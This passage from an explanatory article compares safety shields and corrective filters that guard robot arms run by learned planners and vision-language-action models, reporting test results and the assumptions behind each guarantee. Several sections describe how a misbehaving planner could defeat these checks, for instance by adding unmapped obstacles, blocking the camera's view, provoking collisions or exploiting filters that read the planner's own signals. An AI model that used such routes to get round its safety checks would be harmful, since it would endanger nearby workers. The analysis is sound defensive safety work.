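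The computer also has to finish each check on time. In the framework's tests, a check took 0.41 ms on average, well within the real robot's 6 ms control cycle, but individual checks could take longer. If a check finishes late, the shield has to treat it as failed and brake.

### What the shield saves

The framework's own shield, SARA, extends this algorithm to allow limited contact. To compare it with other safeguards, the researchers made 30 three-minute recordings of six people doing five tasks in a robot's workspace, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling a module. They then simulated an arm moving parts back and forth through the same space, and measured how much of its motion it completed compared with an arm that had no safeguard.

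| Safeguard | Motion completed, blunt tool | Provably safe, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Constant limit of 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Dynamic separation monitoring, with a verified stop | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit of 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Speed limit based on the arm's effective mass | 83.4% | No |
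| SARA, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed stop zone and dynamic separation monitoring are both meant to ensure that the moving arm never touches anyone. Checking for a safe stop in every cycle raised the share of motion completed from 6.8% to 59.2% without requiring more trust in the planner. In these tasks, someone was inside the fixed zone almost all the time, so the gain would be smaller in a cell that people only walk past.

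The robot was switched off during the recordings, so nobody was reacting to it. The researchers therefore also ran a real arm beside a user doing the same tasks. The arm completed 93.7% of the unshielded motion with SARA and 55.9% with dynamic separation monitoring, close to the simulated results. These percentages are for ordinary pick-and-place work, and a misbehaving planner could make the arm much less productive under either method.

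The two methods that rely on 0.25 m/s get a "No" in the table because even a light robot with a sharp tool can injure somebody at that speed. In one test, the researchers' arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg, which gives it 0.13 J of kinetic energy at that speed. Their limit for clamping a hand against a sharp edge is 0.02 J. The method based on effective mass gets a "No" because its calculation assumes that the person is standing still. Neither reason has to do with trust in the planner.

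### Allowing contact changes the bound

SARA completed 33 percentage points more motion than dynamic separation monitoring. About 23 of those points come from allowing contact with energy below an injury limit. The other 10 come from distinguishing contacts that could clamp a person from contacts that leave the body free to recoil.

The distinction between clamped and free contact matters most for sharp tools. When an edge strikes a hand, the energy limit is 0.02 J if the hand is clamped and 0.375 J if it is free. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg, those limits correspond to speeds of about 0.1 m/s and 0.42 m/s.

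SARA assumes that a contact could clamp a person unless it can rule this out. It rules out clamping if no table, wall or second link is within the person's reach, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. This requires a map of everything that could trap a person, which SARA assumes doesn't change over time.

A planner can make that assumption false by setting a heavy crate on the bench. If the map doesn't include the crate, the shield may apply the limit for a free hand when the hand is trapped between the crate and the tool. The limit would then be about 19 times too high for a sharp edge. The integrator can avoid this by treating every contact as clamping, which doesn't require the map. In the simulation, that reduced completed motion from 92.6% to 82.3%.

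Protecting against a planner that picks up a sharp part reduces throughput much less. With sharp tools instead of blunt ones, SARA still completed 92.5% of the motion, because most possible contacts left the person free to recoil. An integrator who can't be sure what the gripper will hold therefore loses little throughput by assuming the object is sharp.

The researchers tested the contact limits on the real arm. To test clamping, they pressed four tool shapes against a force-measuring device set to imitate five parts of the body. They took five measurements for each combination of tool and body part, and none exceeded the limit. Limiting the energy of the first impact doesn't prevent the arm from continuing to squeeze, so a separate force sensor stopped the arm within 100 ms of contact. To test free contacts, they had the arm strike pendulums of six different masses, and none received more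 energy than the shield allowed.

These tests don't cover someone who moves into the arm. SARA assumes that the person does not actively move into hurtful contact, so it treats the impact as never faster than the arm. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.42 m/s hits it at 2.02 m/s, with about 23 times the energy the shield allowed for. Stopping the arm first would reduce that energy by more than a third but wouldn't prevent the blow. A planner could provoke such a collision by moving the arm into the path of a hand that is already reaching for something.

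### Shielding a learned policy

Vision-language-action models produce actions in chunks, so a shield that stops the arm after every action makes it slow, and one that skips intermediate actions makes it less precise. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) introduces PACS, a method that turns each chunk into one smooth trajectory, checks it up to 1,000 times a second, and brakes the arm along it when necessary.

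In three simulated tasks with a ball moving around the table, the policy succeeded in 91% of attempts without any safeguard. With PACS, it succeeded in 69% when the shield ruled out contact and 72% when it allowed gentle contact. With a filter that steers the arm away from obstacles, it succeeded in only 4%. PACS converts actions into motion differently from the unprotected controller, so braking may not account for the whole drop from 91%.

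Their explanation is that steering puts the arm in positions absent from the training demonstrations, where the policy's next actions are unreliable. Braking keeps the arm on the path the policy chose. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that stopping the arm doesn't produce inputs unlike those in training. On this evidence, a verified stop can be better for both production and safety.

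### Filters that correct actions instead of stopping

Most recent filters for vision-language-action models do steer. They use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the arm is clear of an obstacle and zero at the boundary. At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to a stationary obstacle and α is 10 per second, the arm may approach at no more than 1 m/s from 10 cm away, and at no more than 0.1 m/s from 1 cm away.

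This rule alone does not guarantee that the arm can brake in time. At 15 cm, it would allow 1.5 m/s, but the illustrative arm needs 22.5 cm to stop from that speed. Such filters often assume that the arm can change speed instantly. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the filter's guarantee holds for a real arm only if its motor controller follows the commanded speeds closely enough.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a filter, called AEGIS, with α set to 10. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object, depth cameras measure it, and the filter keeps the gripper outside an ellipsoid drawn around it. In 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects as obstacles, the filter raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from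 57.8% to 67.5%, because a robot often blocks its own way when it knocks things over.

The obstacles here didn't move, so the filter had less to correct, which would explain why the result seems to contradict the 4% in PACS's comparison. Hu and colleagues saw the same side effect. After a correction, the arm sometimes ended up higher than in most of the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically.

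*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the method to moving objects and guarded the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. Collisions fell from 65.6% of simulated episodes to 27.3%. On a small real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Two other filters from 2026 use different definitions of an obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoids any space that depth cameras show as occupied. KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tracks every movable object and avoids all except the one the planner is reaching for.

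| Filter | What it avoids | Episodes with a collision, unfiltered | Episodes with a collision, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | One object named by a vision-language model | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| Multi-link filter | One named object, tracked as it moves | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | All tracked objects except the planner's target | 76.3% | 26.9% |
| VLPSA | All space that the depth cameras show as occupied | 76.9% | 8.8% |

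The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the filters precisely. It shows that all of them prevent many collisions and that none comes near a worst-case bound. The collisions are with objects such as cartons and cups, but a rate of 8.8% would be intolerable if the obstacle were a worker's hand.

### Who names the hazard

AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the vision-language model identifies the hazard correctly and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to cases where these assumptions fail, and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard. One cleaning step discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which could remove the points on a long handle.

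In Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model made the filter guard the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes. The average collision rate didn't reveal these errors. The same plausible but wrong phrase caused all six, so repeating the query might not have helped.

When a hazard moved 30 cm during the episode, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion instead of camera images only reduced the collision rate from 22.4% to 18.4%. The filter also approximates how the links move, leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and does not account for the hazard's movement between updates.

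VLPSA's approach is easier to defend because a depth camera can detect that a space is occupied without identifying the object in it. Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the measured obstacles are at least as large as the real ones. That is the same kind of assumption as SARA's bound on measurement error. An engineer can test it by measuring real obstacles, which is much easier than establishing that a language model will never overlook a hand.

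### When no safe correction exists

A corrective filter needs a safe alternative to the planner's command. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested how often the planner's own proposals include one. The filter copied the exact state of a simulation, ran the planner's proposed half-second of motion in the copy, and tried other proposals from the same planner if the first was unsafe. A motion counted as unsafe if, for example, it pushed another object more than 5 mm or pressed with more than 200 N.

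The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points in the main benchmarks. But in 43 to 44% of the cases where the planner's first proposal was unsafe, all 64 proposals that Bolla tried were unsafe, so even with perfect prediction there was no safe one to choose. Much of the improvement came from two simple fallback motions, such as lifting the gripper, that did not come from the planner.

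Learned predictors did much worse than the exact simulation. They could recognise dangerous situations, but when Bolla had them rank a safe proposal against an unsafe one from the same situation, they were right only about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A typical error of 3 mm in measured position removed 70% of the improvement in one set of tasks and 34% in another. A shield based on reachable sets handles such an error by keeping the arm 3 mm farther away, but Bolla's tasks involve working so close to objects that this isn't always possible.

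Filters differ in what they do when they find no safe correction. Agarwal's filter executes the planner's original command and records that it did so. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the policy's own action if no alternative passes its checks. This may be reasonable for keeping a well-behaved robot working, but it removes protection in the situations where a misbehaving planner can do the most harm. Such a planner could also steer the arm into a position where the filter's constraints conflict.

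KNOWS stops the arm instead, which is better but may be too late. It commands the stop only after failing to find a correction, and it doesn't check beforehand that the arm has enough room to brake. A shield always has a safe option because it refuses any step that would leave it without one.

Nguyen and colleagues show a similar problem with the task, where an action that is safe in itself can still lead to a dead end from which the policy can't finish. Steering can also leave the arm stuck or moving in circles. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that these filters can create resting points and cycles that the original controller didn't have. A shield that brakes can leave the arm stuck too. A stuck arm holds up production but doesn't endanger anyone.

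### When the planner and the filter fail together

An independent filter is valuable because it probably won't fail when the planner does. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 attempts and the filter misses one dangerous move in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous move gets through once in 100,000 attempts. But if half of the planner's errors come from glare that also blinds the filter, one gets through about once in 2,000 attempts.

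Some filters use the same cameras as the planner. In one experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the policy lifting an open bag and the learned filter meant to prevent spills used the same colour images. A printed patch or unusual lighting that misleads the policy could therefore mislead the filter too.

KNOWS goes further by using the planner's internal signals. Attention heads in a vision-language-action model weight different parts of the image, and Park and colleagues found one whose weights reliably show which object the model is about to approach. The filter reads that head at every step and removes that object from its list of obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats everything as an obstacle.

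This is fast and works well while the planner is reaching for the right object. With moving obstacles, it cut the collision rate to 26.9%, compared with 70.8% for a filter that located one obstacle at the start and never updated its position. But if the system also tracked people's hands and the planner mistook a hand for the part it should pick up, the attention head would probably point to the hand, and the filter would then stop protecting it.

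The planner can also affect the filter's information about obstacles. When the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, KNOWS treats the object as if it were still at its last known position. A planner that held the arm in front of a moving obstacle could make the filter check for collisions at a position the obstacle has already left.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) lets learned components rank the planner's proposals but not approve them, so that errors in those components don't weaken the protection. A separate check with fixed rules rejects any proposal that breaks a safety constraint, whatever its learned score. If the check rejects every proposal, the robot must perform a braking motion that engineers verified in advance before it can back up, try new proposals or ask a person for help.

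A corrective filter could also sit between the planner and a shield that checks for a safe stop. The shield would check the corrected command like any other proposal. If the filter identified the wrong object, the arm might knock over a carton or stop more often, but the shield would still block any step that left the arm without a safe stop. Zhong and colleagues' fixed check still depends on sensors not reporting occupied space as free, and their guarantee doesn't cover blind spots or unmodelled loads.
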